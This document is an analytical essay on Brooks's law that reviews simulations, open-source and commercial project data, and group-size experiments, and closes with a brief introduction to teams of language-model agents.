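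In the exercise, three experienced programmers have to write a program of 500 function points, a measure of program size. On day 100 their manager adds either two or five newcomers, who need 20 days to become experienced and each take up a quarter of a veteran's time. The calculated finish is day 509 with the original three, day 402 with two newcomers and day 495 with five.

The two newcomers raise total output from the day they arrive, so adding them would help at any stage. Adding five newcomers cuts output by a third during training and afterwards raises it only about 5 percent above that of the original three. The five would delay the project if the original three had less than 140 days of work left. Students are supposed to find that their simulation confirms Brooks's law, but it doesn't for either group on day 100.

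Team productivity peaks at about 6 people under one formula and at 50 under the other. A modeller can therefore make the same hiring decision look harmful or helpful by changing the communication formula, especially for teams between those sizes.

### The order of the tasks

All of these calculations assume that anyone can take on any of the remaining work. In *Brooks' Law Revisited*, Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) used system dynamics to study projects in which some tasks must wait for others. They too found that adding people always raised the cost, but it delayed the project only when the tasks were sequential to a certain degree. An encyclopedia entry on *Brooks's Law* quotes two reasons they gave for the exceptions. Enough time may remain to absorb the newcomers, and the project may still have fewer people than it can use.

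Hsia and colleagues also found that each project has a time limit, T, and that the outcome depends on whether the manager adds enough people before T. This limit plays the same role as the break-even point for the team of six, but it also depends on the order of the tasks.

That order can make hiring harmful even when plenty of work remains. Suppose that the 60 units in the first example include a chain of ten that one veteran must do in order. Without newcomers, the project takes ten weeks. If three newcomers join and this veteran teaches none of them, the chain takes 10.8 weeks, because the veteran works at 90 percent efficiency after the third week. If the veteran spends half of the first three weeks teaching, the chain takes 12.4 weeks. Newcomers who would have saved more than a week in the first example therefore delay this project by more than two, although the rest of the team finishes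 its share early. A manager could avoid most of this delay by choosing other teachers, but only if someone had identified the critical path.

### Managing a simulated project

The simulated managers follow a fixed rule, so the simulations don't show whether people would handle the delays better. In *Coping with staffing delays in software project management* (Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Bosley, 1999), volunteers took the manager's place in a laboratory experiment. Participants did poorly on project cost and completion time when they faced a delay in either hiring or assimilation. Assimilation delays hurt their performance more than hiring delays, and those who faced both did considerably worse than those who faced one.

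*An Experimental Investigation of Time Delays in Software Project Staffing* (Bosley, 1994) describes an experiment in which about 50 graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California managed a simulated software project. The simulation drew on data from a NASA project and began with an estimate of 1,111 person-days and 320 working days. Every 40 simulated days, the students read a status report and chose a staffing level. Their course grade depended on finishing on schedule at the lowest cost.

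Bosley randomly assigned participants to four groups, each with a hiring delay of 12 or 60 days and an assimilation delay of 9 or 80 days. In the group with both long delays, anyone the manager requested after day 180 would not be fully productive by the deadline. Participants knew their group's delays.

The groups' staffing levels did not differ significantly, but their distance from the best possible levels did. The group with both long delays was furthest from the best levels. Bosley concludes that managers cope better with one delay than with several. This is plausible, but students running a game may cope worse than experienced managers who know their staff.

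The experiment is weaker evidence for Brooks's law itself. Bosley uses the law to explain why late hiring hurt one of the groups, but he did not compare that group with one that stopped hiring. Under the experiment's instructions, a newcomer is also half as productive as an experienced person and takes up a quarter of one colleague's time. Each newcomer therefore adds more work from the first day than teaching takes away, and only communication losses could turn that gain into a loss. The participants' main difficulty was predicting how many people they would need several months later.

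### How much work is really left

Caulfield and colleagues simulated a smaller project, in which eight developers had about 12 months to do 90 person-months of work. Under the simulation's assumptions about inexperience, rework and resignations, the project took just over 24 months. In the eighth month, the manager realized the project would be late and decided to hire four more people, who began to arrive in the tenth.

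Caulfield and colleagues found that the extra people brought the finish forward only marginally, and that doubling the team saved just one more month. The break-even formula would suggest a substantial gain from hiring, since more than half the project was still ahead. The researchers inferred that there was "some constraining force" but reported no runs that removed their assumptions one at a time to find it. They also caution that such models are meant to reveal patterns such as growth or decline, not to predict dates.

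The newcomers' ability can also change the result. *Reassessing Brooks' law through consideration of manpower abilities* (2011) describes simulations in which a late project's schedule improved significantly when the people who joined were capable enough. In the first example, hiring always raises cost, but only because nobody who joins is better than the people already there. Hiring a sufficiently able person could avoid that increase.

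Simulations can show that hiring makes a project later when too little work remains to make up for the time spent on training, when added communication cancels out the newcomers' work, or when teaching delays work on the critical path. Only records of real projects can show how often these conditions occur, because the modeller chooses a simulation's training times, communication formula and amount of remaining work.

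Managers of late projects often don't know how much work remains. McConnell (1999) argues in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* that the law implicitly applies only to a project's final phases, and asks how a manager can know when those have begun. Suppose the manager of the six people believes that 24 units remain when the true number is 48. By this estimate, adding three people would delay the finish by about two days, so the manager refuses them. With 48 units left, they would have cut the remaining time from 8 weeks to 7.3.

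## Records of real software projects

Most of the recent evidence on team size comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and usually change. Its developers use version-control systems, which store every change with its author and date. Many work on GitHub, the most popular hosting site. Researchers download these histories and count commits, the sets of changes developers submit. The histories show who contributed each week and how much code they changed, but rarely when anyone planned to finish.

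### The open-source dispute

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, reported that developers produce more per head in larger groups. They studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors, counting the commits and the developers who made them in each five-day window. Commits grew superlinearly, as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied commits by about 2.5 and raised commits per developer by about a quarter. For the Apache Web Server the exponent was about 1.5, so doubling the group multiplied commits by about 2.8.

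One of two proposed explanations is that one developer's work prompts more work from others. A commit may contain a fault that someone else fixes, or add a feature that others build on, so colleagues make each other more productive.

The other explanation assumes only that developers contribute very unequally, not that they interact. Suppose the share of developers who make more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ. In a group of c developers, the largest contributor typically makes about r commits, where r is the level that only one of the c is expected to exceed, so c/r^μ = 1 and r = c^(1/μ). If μ is less than 1, this person makes a substantial share of the group's commits, so the group's total also grows as c^(1/μ). With μ = 3/4, the exponent is 4/3. A larger group then produces more per head only because it is more likely to include someone extraordinarily productive. A manager who hires ordinary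 programmers would not get this gain. A company running many copies of one AI model probably wouldn't either, since the copies' output should vary much less than that of volunteers.

The five-day windows may also exaggerate the exponent, because anything that makes a project busy tends to raise both the number of active developers and the number of commits. Suppose that in a quiet week 4 of a project's 10 developers make one commit each, and that in the week before a release 8 of them make three each. The number of active developers doubles and the number of commits rises from 4 to 24, which implies an exponent of 2.6 even though the team has not grown.

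Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, reached the opposite conclusion from 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits by more than 30,000 developers. They counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as part of the team, because a developer who had gone longer without committing had less than a 10 percent chance of returning. They measured output by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one version of a text into another. They did not use the number of commits because commits vary enormously in size, and programmers follow the maxim "commit early, commit often", which probably makes commits smaller as teams grow.

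By this measure, output per head fell as the team grew in all 58 projects. This is the Ringelmann effect, named after an engineer who observed it in people pulling on a rope. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to the study, quotes an exponent of −0.86 for edited characters per team member as a function of team size, across all the projects together. Doubling the team therefore cut output per head by 45 percent and raised total output by only 10 percent.

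To look for a cause of the fall in output per head, Scholtes and colleagues built networks linking developers who had edited the same parts of the code. The number of links grew faster than the number of developers, and output per head fell most steeply in projects where the average number of links per developer rose fastest. This is consistent with coordination slowing people down, although shared editing only roughly indicates how much coordination a team needs.

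The 295-day window can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose five regulars write nearly all of a project's code. The project becomes popular, and within a year 95 visitors each correct a few spelling mistakes. The measured team has grown from 5 to 100, so output per head falls by about 95 percent, although the regulars work as fast as before. Scholtes and colleagues still found a decline when they repeated their analysis without people who had committed only once, but this analysis would still count visitors who committed two or three times.

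In their reply, Maillart and Sornette objected to the use of averages because, when contributions are as unequal as they found, larger samples contain bigger outliers and the average never settles. They also objected to the choice of projects, since the other study had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50 contributors, while 134 of the 164 in their own sample had fewer than 50. They concluded that superlinear growth holds for at most 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite finding may hold for larger projects. This is a considerable retreat from the 2014 abstract, which claimed the effect for groups of five to a few hundred.

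### Each method on the other's data

If the two studies disagreed because they chose different projects, each study's method would give the other study's result when applied to the other study's projects. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*. They first reproduced both sets of results. To do so, they had to email both teams for details the papers omitted. One team confirmed that the 2014 study had counted the files changed in each commit rather than the number of commits.

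Swapping the projects between the two methods hardly changed the results. With the five-day method, Gut and Goldman found superlinear growth in 55 of the 58 large projects. With the 295-day method, they found sublinear growth in 130 of the 159 projects they could still locate from the other sample. The choice of projects therefore explained only a small part of the disagreement, and they then looked for biases in the methods.

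The five-day method contained an undisclosed significance filter. Sornette and colleagues estimated a separate exponent for each 250-day period of a project and averaged them, but Gut and Goldman could reproduce the published averages only by leaving out every period whose p-value was 0.01 or higher. The p-value here is the probability of finding a relationship at least that strong if the true exponent were zero, whereas the dispute is about whether the exponent exceeds 1. Periods in which extra developers added almost nothing have exponents near zero, so they fail the test and are left out of the average. For example, if three periods have exponents of 0.2, 1.1 and 1.4, their average is 0.9. Leaving out the first raises the average to 1.25, so the project appears superlinear instead of sublinear. Removing the filter lowered the average exponent by about 15 percent.

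The 295-day method handled the beginning of each project poorly. Programmers often work privately for months before they put their code on GitHub, so the record shows one or two people producing months of work in a few days, and every later, larger team looks slow by comparison. Because this method fits one line to a project's whole history, a burst at the start changes the slope of the entire line. With the five-day method, the burst affects only the first 250-day period.

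Gut and Goldman removed the first 330 days of every project, which left less than 5 percent of the projects with too little data. They offer early code imports only as a possible explanation for the change that followed. New projects may also progress quickly because programmers have little existing code to work around. In either case, the small team does not cause the fast start.

| Method | Superlinear in the 2014 sample | Superlinear in the 58 large projects |
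|---|---|---|
| Five-day, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Five-day, no filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| 295-day, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| 295-day, first 330 days removed | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Even with both corrections, the five-day method classifies about 85 percent of all the projects as superlinear, and the 295-day method about 37 percent. Window length is an obvious possible cause of the remaining gap. A five-day window counts only people who are busy at that moment, which favours a superlinear result, while a 295-day window includes many who have left, which favours a sublinear one. Gut and Goldman did not test this explanation.

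Gut and Goldman also describe a study by Murić and colleagues of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Output grew faster than team size, but this effect began to weaken above ten people. Teams were more productive when a few developers did most of the work. Murić and colleagues measured this concentration with an effective team size, which equals the headcount if everyone contributes equally and shrinks as the work becomes concentrated. If one of ten people does 91 percent of the work and the others do 1 percent each, the effective size is only about 1.65. Such a team resembles Brooks's surgical team, in which one person writes the program and the others help.

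### A larger and more balanced sample

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the question with better data. The team included all three researchers from the 58-project study. They started from a database of more than 125 million GitHub repositories. After they excluded personal projects, copies, very small projects and those that lasted less than 100 days, about 1.8 million were left.

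Most of these projects had tiny teams, so a random sample would have contained hardly any large ones. Gote and colleagues therefore divided the active projects into ten bands, each covering teams about twice as large as the band below, and sampled from each. This gave them 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. They merged the names and email addresses that each person had used for commits, and discarded the largest and smallest 2.5 percent of commits to exclude code imports and automated changes.

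They divided each history into 42-week windows, which gave 1,188 observations, and measured output per head in eight ways. Some measures count commits, lines or characters. Others, such as Halstead effort, use the structure of the code. Halstead effort estimates the mental work of writing a program from the number and variety of its symbols. Most of the eight measures gave very similar results, so the choice between commits and characters probably mattered less to the earlier dispute than the choice of windows.

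On all eight measures, output per head was lower in larger teams, by 13 to 21 percent with each doubling of team size. But team size alone explained at most 11 percent of the variation. Small teams were not always productive, since output per head among them differed by a factor of up to 10,000.

Gote and colleagues then added two measures of how people worked together: the average number of colleagues whose code each developer edited, and the share of edits that developers made to code someone else had written. They found that among teams alike on both measures, output per person fell by 22 to 30 percent with each doubling of team size, which is the figure they emphasize.

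The second estimate may not be the better one. Developers who change more code usually touch the work of more colleagues, so the number of colleagues is partly a measure of output, and holding it constant removes some of the output the study is trying to explain. Developers in larger teams also edited the code of more colleagues, at least up to about 50 people, so a manager who doubles a team can't expect that number to stay the same. The figures of 13 to 21 percent describe what larger teams produced. Those of 22 to 30 percent come from a comparison that holds the number of colleagues constant, which few managers could arrange.

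### What happens to total output

Gote and colleagues present their results as support for Brooks's law, but a fall in output per person is not the same as a fall in total output, and neither is the same as a later finish. If a team doubles and each member produces 22 to 30 percent less, the team produces about 1.4 to 1.56 times as much. Without the two extra measures, the factor is 1.58 to 1.74.

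If the pattern without the extra measures held from 10 developers to 1,000, total output would rise by a factor of 21 to 40. That is far less than the hundredfold increase in staff, and it would be a poor bargain for an employer paying salaries. But output would not approach a ceiling, because every doubling of staff would multiply it by the same factor, whereas under Amdahl's formula each doubling brings a smaller proportional gain than the last.

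The straight-line fit may hide a peak in total output. Gote and colleagues also fitted a curve that allows output per person to rise and then fall. The fitted coefficients imply that, on most measures, total output would peak only in teams larger than any in the sample. Measured by Halstead effort, it would peak at roughly 500 to 600 people, well within the sample's range. This evidence for a peak is weak, because only six of the projects had more than 871 members and the curvature for Halstead effort was no longer statistically significant once they included the two measures of collaboration.

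In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) checked whether such findings depend on the software that extracts data from project histories. They repeated part of the study with four extraction tools (Codeface, git2net, GrimoireLab and Kaiaulu). Limited computing power restricted them to ten projects. Some of the original analysis code was missing, so they rebuilt it with help from one of the original authors and used the same version for all four tools.

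Hoess and colleagues found that output per head fell as teams grew with every tool, whether they measured output by commits, functions changed or Halstead effort, so they call the conclusion stable. The individual results were less stable. For example, developers who worked with more colleagues were more productive according to three tools but less productive according to GrimoireLab, which builds networks without recording who edited whose code, so the researchers had to substitute a different count. This discrepancy makes the estimate of 22 to 30 percent less secure, because the estimate depends on this kind of measure.

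They tested for stability by checking whether the exponent for output per head stayed below zero. Total output still grows with team size if that exponent is above −1, and shrinks if it is below. The table shows what each study's exponents imply when a team doubles.

| Study and measure | Exponent for output per head | Change in output per head | Total output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues, commits | about 0.33 | +26% | 2.5 |
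| Scholtes and colleagues, characters | −0.86 | −45% | 1.10 |
| Gote and colleagues, team size only | −0.20 to −0.34 | −13 to −21% | 1.58 to 1.74 |
| Gote and colleagues, collaboration held constant | −0.36 to −0.52 | −22 to −30% | 1.4 to 1.56 |
| Hoess and colleagues, commits | −0.46 to −0.54 | −27 to −31% | 1.38 to 1.45 |
| Hoess and colleagues, functions | −0.90 to −0.95 | −46 to −48% | 1.04 to 1.07 |
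| Hoess and colleagues, Halstead effort | −1.03 to −1.21 | −51 to −57% | 0.86 to 0.98 |

Measured by Halstead effort, the larger teams in the replication produced less in total than the smaller ones. This is the only result in the table that fits the popular idea that adding people can reduce total output, and it did not hold when Hoess and colleagues used the original study's data for the same ten projects. The exponent was then −0.35, which would mean that total output rises by more than half each time team size doubles. Since the projects are the same, the difference presumably comes from the rebuilt analysis or from how the tools extracted the data. These records give good evidence that output per head is lower in larger open-source teams when researchers count everyone active over many months. They cannot establish how much an additional developer contributes, or whether that contribution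 is ever negative.

### Commercial projects

Companies set deadlines and assign people to projects, so their records come closer to the situation Brooks described. Scholtes and colleagues review several large collections of these records. Blackburn and colleagues (1996) surveyed projects in Japan, the United States and Western Europe and found that larger teams were less productive. Maxwell and colleagues (1996) found the same in 99 European Space Agency projects totaling more than five million lines of code, and thought that communication and coordination were probably the cause.

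Comstock and colleagues (2011) examined more than 4,000 industrial projects and found that "doubling the team size does not halve the time required". They also argued that the best team size depends on the size of the project. Their finding fits Brooks's argument that men and months are not interchangeable, as well as Amdahl's law and any other theory in which adding people speeds up work less than proportionally. It does not show whether the larger teams finished later than smaller ones would have.

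Other studies of commercial records test whether large projects cost more per unit of software than small ones. Premraj and colleagues (2005) studied more than 600 projects from Finnish companies and found no significant evidence that they do. Lavazza and colleagues used a database from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which collects project data from industry and measures output in function points, a count of what the software does for its users. Gut and Goldman report that they had to discard more than half of the records because of poor data quality. In most of the remaining data, they could establish neither economies nor diseconomies of scale. Larger projects cost less per unit than smaller ones among those written in Java or Visual Basic and among some types of enhancement project, and cost more only among those written in the older language PL/I.

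Overstaffing can cause severe losses even if costs rise in proportion to the size of the software. Suppose a company assigns 5 people to a small program and 10 to a program twice as large, and both teams take a year. The cost per unit of software is the same, but this doesn't show what would have happened if the company had assigned 10 people to the small program, which is the decision Brooks's law is about.

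Averages over many projects can also hide changes in how a team works. Scholtes and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues (2009), who found three ranges of team size in open-source projects. Below ten developers, coordination effort was similar from team to team. In somewhat larger teams, it grew more slowly than the number of people, probably because they had divided the software into separate modules. Beyond a critical size, it grew rapidly. If commercial teams behave the same way, the coordination effort an extra person adds depends heavily on how the work is organized, and a single exponent will be wrong for many team sizes.

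### Why these records do not test Brooks's law

To test Brooks's law, a researcher needs late projects that people joined after they fell behind, their finish dates, and some idea of when they would have finished without the new people. Open-source histories seldom include late projects, because few open-source projects have deadlines. Many also have no finish date, and Gote and colleagues deliberately selected projects that developers were still working on.

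Open-source contributors also decide for themselves whether to join. In Brooks's account, a manager assigns newcomers to a project, and a veteran has to stop work to teach them. A volunteer can study the code for weeks before making a first commit and is not counted as a team member until then. Volunteers who find the code too difficult give up and never appear in the record. The histories therefore omit much of the time newcomers spend learning, and they show the time veterans spend teaching only as a drop in the veterans' own output.

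Volunteers may also prefer projects that are already doing well. A successful release attracts users, and some of them become contributors, so the team grows because its output was high. This would make large teams look productive. Other factors make large teams look slow. For example, a project whose software is nearly complete may have many contributors but little left to write.

Managers have the most reason to add people when a project is in trouble. Suppose a firm has 100 projects. Fifty finish one month late without added staff. The other fifty would finish eight months late, but their managers add people and they finish six months late. The projects that received help overran their schedules by five months more than the others, although the help saved two months each time. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that adding people delays projects.

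Medicine has the same difficulty, since intensive care patients die more often than other patients because they are sicker. A researcher can reduce the bias by comparing projects that were equally late when the manager decided whether to add workers. But the manager also knows things that are not in the records, such as whether the design is sound or whether the best programmer is about to resign.

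The bias can also make adding people look better than it is. Managers may refuse to add people to projects they consider hopeless, and companies often cancel such projects, leaving no completion date to compare. A late project can also meet its deadline by dropping features, and if managers add staff at the same time, the new people may get the credit. Stutzke's example of a late project that doubled its staff and met the original date has this weakness. It shows that a team can add people and still finish on time, but no one knows when the original team would have finished.

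### A comparison that would test it

A proper test would compare late projects that differ only in whether they received more people. A large firm could decide in advance that a project is late when its forecast exceeds the schedule by 20 percent. Someone outside the project would then estimate the remaining work, and the firm would use a lottery to decide whether the project received more people or kept its existing team. The firm would measure how long both groups of projects took to deliver the same features at the same quality.

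To keep the comparison fair, the firm would have to count each project in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if its manager later broke the rules and hired. Otherwise the projects in the worst trouble would move from one group to the other. The firm would also have to count cancelled projects as unfinished rather than drop them from the results.

The firm would need many late projects. A common rule of thumb sets the size of each group at 16 × (spread/effect)², which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If the remaining times vary by about 50 percent around their average and hiring changes them by 20 percent, each group needs about 100 projects. Even 200 late projects might not be enough, because hiring could help projects with plenty of work left and harm those near the end, and the two effects could cancel. McConnell argues that the law applies only to the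 final phases, which would produce this mixture. To detect it, the firm would have to compare projects separately at each stage, with about 200 projects per stage.

Few firms would randomly assign extra staff among 200 troubled projects, but staffing sometimes depends on events unrelated to the projects themselves. When a company cancels a project for commercial reasons, its programmers may join whichever late project is nearest. A researcher could compare the projects that received them with equally late ones in offices where nobody became available. A researcher could also study a company that adds staff only when a project's forecast overrun exceeds 20 percent. Projects at 19 and 21 percent should be much alike, except that only the latter receive help. This second comparison works only if managers cannot adjust their forecasts to get the staff they want, and they have an incentive to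 do so.

A researcher could use AI agents to compare the same project with and without added workers. A human team can finish a project only once, but a researcher can save a half-written program and the agents' working notes, then make as many copies as the budget allows. Half the copies would continue with the original four agents and half with eight. Every copy starts from the same point, so no manager's judgement affects which ones receive help. The researcher could also repeat the test with more or less of the work remaining.

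## Controlled experiments on human groups

Experimenters can avoid the selection problems of project records by assigning people at random to work alone or in groups of different sizes. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, team size is the cause. Experimenters can also create situations that never occur in a company, such as a worker believing that five colleagues are helping when nobody is. The main drawback is that the tasks have to be short.

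### Pulling on a rope

In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how much force workers could apply when pushing or pulling a load. He published his results in 1913. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) explains that he mainly wanted to compare methods of pushing and pulling, and that group performance was a secondary interest.

*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three people with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg. Three people therefore achieved 85 percent of the sum of their separate pulls, and eight achieved only 49 percent. Increasing the group from three to eight added only about 18 kg per extra person. For decades, psychologists knew these figures only from a short German summary published in 1927.

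These figures fit Brooks's pair count well. The psychologist Ivan Steiner showed that the loss was proportional to the number of pairs in the group. Two people form one pair and lose 14 percent of one person's pull. Eight people form 28 pairs and lose about four times one person's pull, or 14 to 15 percent per pair. If this pattern continued, the total pull would peak at seven or eight people and fall to zero at about fifteen.

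Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the experiment with 17 groups of six male students. They built a frame with footrests to prevent slipping, held the rope taut so that nobody had to support its weight, and measured the pull electronically. Each student pulled alone and in groups of every size up to six. Pairs achieved 91 percent of the sum of their separate pulls, groups of three 82 percent, and groups of six 78 percent. The pair count predicts about 64 percent for groups of six. The difference between groups of three and groups of six was not statistically significant.

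Ingham and colleagues then removed coordination from the task. Each of 36 students put on a blindfold and pulled at the front of the rope, while assistants behind him made sounds of exertion and swayed the rope without pulling. Nobody else's timing could interfere, so any loss had to come from pulling less hard. Students pulled 85 percent as hard as they did alone when they thought two others were helping, and 86 percent as hard when they thought five were.

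Latane and colleagues concluded that reduced effort explains virtually all of the loss in the real groups. That conclusion is reasonable for groups of two or three, but in groups of six reduced effort explains only 14 of the 22 percentage points lost. They also noticed a flaw in the design. Students who weren't pulling watched those who were, so a student who pulled alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder for that reason.

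To keep the audience constant, researchers asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that drowned out all the voices. Real groups of six produced 36 percent of the sound pressure their members produced separately. Students who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74 percent of their solo level. The researchers attributed about half of the loss to reduced effort, which they called social loafing, and half to poor coordination. Some of the coordination loss came from sound waves partly cancelling each other, which has no equivalent in office work.

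Loafing and poor coordination need different remedies. Latane and colleagues suggested that people would loaf less if others could identify their individual contributions, but this would not help people pull a rope at the same moment. The distinction also matters for AI instances, which could have trouble coordinating even if they never loafed.

### Steiner's types of task

Steiner summarized the performance of groups in an equation:

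actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

A group's potential productivity is what its members could achieve if they used their abilities fully and combined them perfectly. Process loss is the shortfall from that potential due to poor coordination and reduced effort. Ringelmann's group of eight had a potential of 504 kg and pulled 248 kg, so its process loss was 256 kg.

How fast the potential grows with group size depends on the task. In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, the potential is the sum of what the members can do. In a disjunctive task, the best member decides the result, as when only one person needs to solve a puzzle and everyone will recognize the answer. In a conjunctive task, the weakest member decides the result, as when climbers on one rope must all turn back if one of them can't go on. The table is based on each person having a 20 percent chance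 of solving the puzzle and a 90 percent chance of completing the climb.

| People | Additive: total pull (one person = 1) | Disjunctive: chance that someone solves the puzzle | Conjunctive: chance that everyone completes the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 49% | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 89% | 35% |
| 30 | 30 | 99.9% | 4% |

In an additive task, an eleventh person adds as much as each of the first ten, so total output falls only if the newcomer's disruption reduces the others' output by more than a tenth. In the puzzle, an eleventh person raises the chance of success only from 89 to 91 percent, so even slight disruption makes the larger group worse. In the climb, adding people lowers the chance of success even without any process loss. Software that a team writes in separate parts is partly conjunctive, because the release has to wait for the last part.

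Steiner's equation describes groups that fall short of their potential. But a group can exceed the potential calculated from its members' separate abilities if discussion leads to an idea that none of them would have had alone. A group that does so has a negative process loss.

### Groups against their best members

*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) reports groups that did exceed this potential. Individuals and groups of two to five had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial, they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, and tested a guess about the code. A well-designed equation reveals more than a simple one. For example, if the numbers are 0 to 9, adding all ten letters gives 45, so the answer identifies the letters for 4 and 5.

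Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and proposed more complex equations. Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006), a separate study of similar puzzles, also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals.

The larger groups in Laughlin's experiment did not differ significantly from groups of three, so the researchers recommended three as the more efficient size. But the number of trials is an incomplete measure of efficiency because a group may spend longer discussing each one. A group of three that needs half as many trials as one person but spends as long on each still uses 50 percent more total working time.

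*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) measured time directly and varied the difficulty of a single kind of problem. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences while obeying rules about who could live near whom. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked complexity by how long a computer program took to find the best assignment.

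After 1,200 people had solved some of these problems alone, the researchers randomly assigned each returning participant to work alone or in a group of three. The 196 groups and 234 individuals with complete data had up to ten minutes for each of five problems. The researchers compared the groups with sets of three individuals, representing each set by either a random member or the member with the best earlier score, speed or efficiency, defined as score divided by time.

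On the simplest problem, groups were considerably less efficient than the individuals chosen for past performance. On the most complex problem, groups were faster than the average individual, as fast as the fastest individual, and more efficient than the most efficient individual. Across all levels of complexity, groups scored higher on solution quality than the average individual. They scored slightly lower than the person with the best earlier scores, but this difference was barely significant.

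The time records suggest why complexity mattered. After finding their best solution, groups spent extra time exploring and more time agreeing to submit an answer. These delays were about the same at every level of complexity, but the time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew with complexity. Groups also failed to submit their best solution 14 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that a leader with the power to end the discussion would reduce the delay, and that software that stored the best solution would also help.

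Even on the most complex problem, the groups saved little time for the labor involved. Three people who divided the work perfectly would finish in a third of the time one of them needs, but these groups only matched their fastest individuals. Throughput would almost certainly be higher if each person took a separate problem.

### Teams of up to 32

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, tested much larger teams on work closer to a real job. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each of the 47 teams had an hour to map damage from a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines. Every team received the same 1,567 Twitter messages and had to identify damage, record its type and location, and check existing records. Team members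 shared a table, a map and chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organize the work.

The researchers verified 49 distinct events and scored each team from 0 to 1, using the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a team's reports that were correct, and recall, the share of the 49 events that it found. A team must do well on both to score high, so one that found 90 percent of the events but got only one in five reports right would score 0.33.

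Scores rose with the total hours a team worked, and they did not peak within the range tested. Smaller teams did worse, even though many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that smaller teams would have done better. The largest teams scored about as well as the 18 to 32 volunteers who had mapped the same messages over 12 hours in 2012, though the comparison is imprecise because the settings differed. The gain from extra hours seemed to shrink as teams grew, but this trend was not statistically significant. Some flattening was inevitable because no team could find more than 49 events.

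Mao and colleagues measured effort by counting each person's actions and weighting them by how long such actions usually took. People in the largest teams exerted about 30 percent less effort than people working alone, so a full team of 32 would still exert about 22 times as much effort as one person. The decline is about 7 percent per doubling of team size, compared with the 13 to 21 percent fall in output per head in open-source projects, although effort is not the same as output. People in larger teams also spent less of their effort classifying events and more of it discarding irrelevant messages, which takes less thought.

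The researchers attributed the decline to social loafing and found it surprising, because they paid people according to both their own active time and their team's score. But one person hardly affects the score of a team of 32, so someone who worked slowly without stopping would lose little pay. Coordination may also explain some of the decline, since a person who reads colleagues' reports to avoid repeating them completes fewer actions and would appear to be loafing. One team of 32 ran out of messages to filter before the hour ended.

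Mao and colleagues compared real teams with pools of the same size, made by combining the reports of randomly chosen people who had worked alone. Small pools generally outscored real teams of the same size. The pools' scores peaked at about eight person-hours and then fell, and pools of 16 or more averaged 0.348, while the real teams of 16 and 32 averaged 0.535. The pooled reports covered more of the events than the real teams' reports, but they also included everyone's mistakes, whereas members of a real team could correct theirs.

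This advantage depends partly on how the researchers combined the solo work. They included every event that anyone in a pool had reported, so a single editor who removed the errors might have closed much of the gap. The large pools also shared most of their members, because only 18 participants had worked alone. The experiment is good evidence that sixteen people need some way to reconcile their findings, but weaker evidence that they need to work together throughout.

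### Short tasks and late arrivals

The participants in these experiments were mostly strangers, and the longest task took an hour. Longer tasks might favor large teams, because their members would have time to specialize. The volunteer organization that mapped the real typhoon began as a single team and later divided into specialized ones. Mao and colleagues expect teams to gain more from working together if they have more time, more experienced members or better instructions. Most of the other groups had no more than six members, too few to show how specialization would affect a large team.

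Short tasks build up little context for a newcomer to learn, so they also leave out the training time that matters greatly in Brooks's account. In the typhoon experiment, everyone took the same tutorial before starting. Some people joined their teams a few minutes late, but they could see their colleagues' work in the shared table and did not need a veteran to explain it.

None of these experimenters tested what happens when people join a team that has already fallen behind. A researcher could adapt the typhoon task by sending eight more people to half of the teams after 45 minutes. That would show whether late arrivals disrupt a team, but they would need so little training that the result would be weak evidence about software projects.

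## Experiments on teams of language models

Experiments on AI agents avoid some of the difficulties of experiments on people. A researcher can give every member of a team the same abilities and instructions, then repeat a task with a team that remembers nothing of the last attempt.

### How a team of agents works

An agent is an instance of a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, such as editing a file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before it requests the next action.

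On a team, several of these loops run at once. Each agent has its own conversation, so it learns what the others are doing from messages and a shared workspace, usually a folder of files and a list of tasks. Either a coordinator assigns the tasks or the agents choose their own from the list. The coordinator can be a person, another agent or a simple program.

Developers measure the cost of running agents in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. An agent usually reprocesses its whole conversation at every step, so a message uses tokens when one agent writes it and again each time the recipient takes another step.

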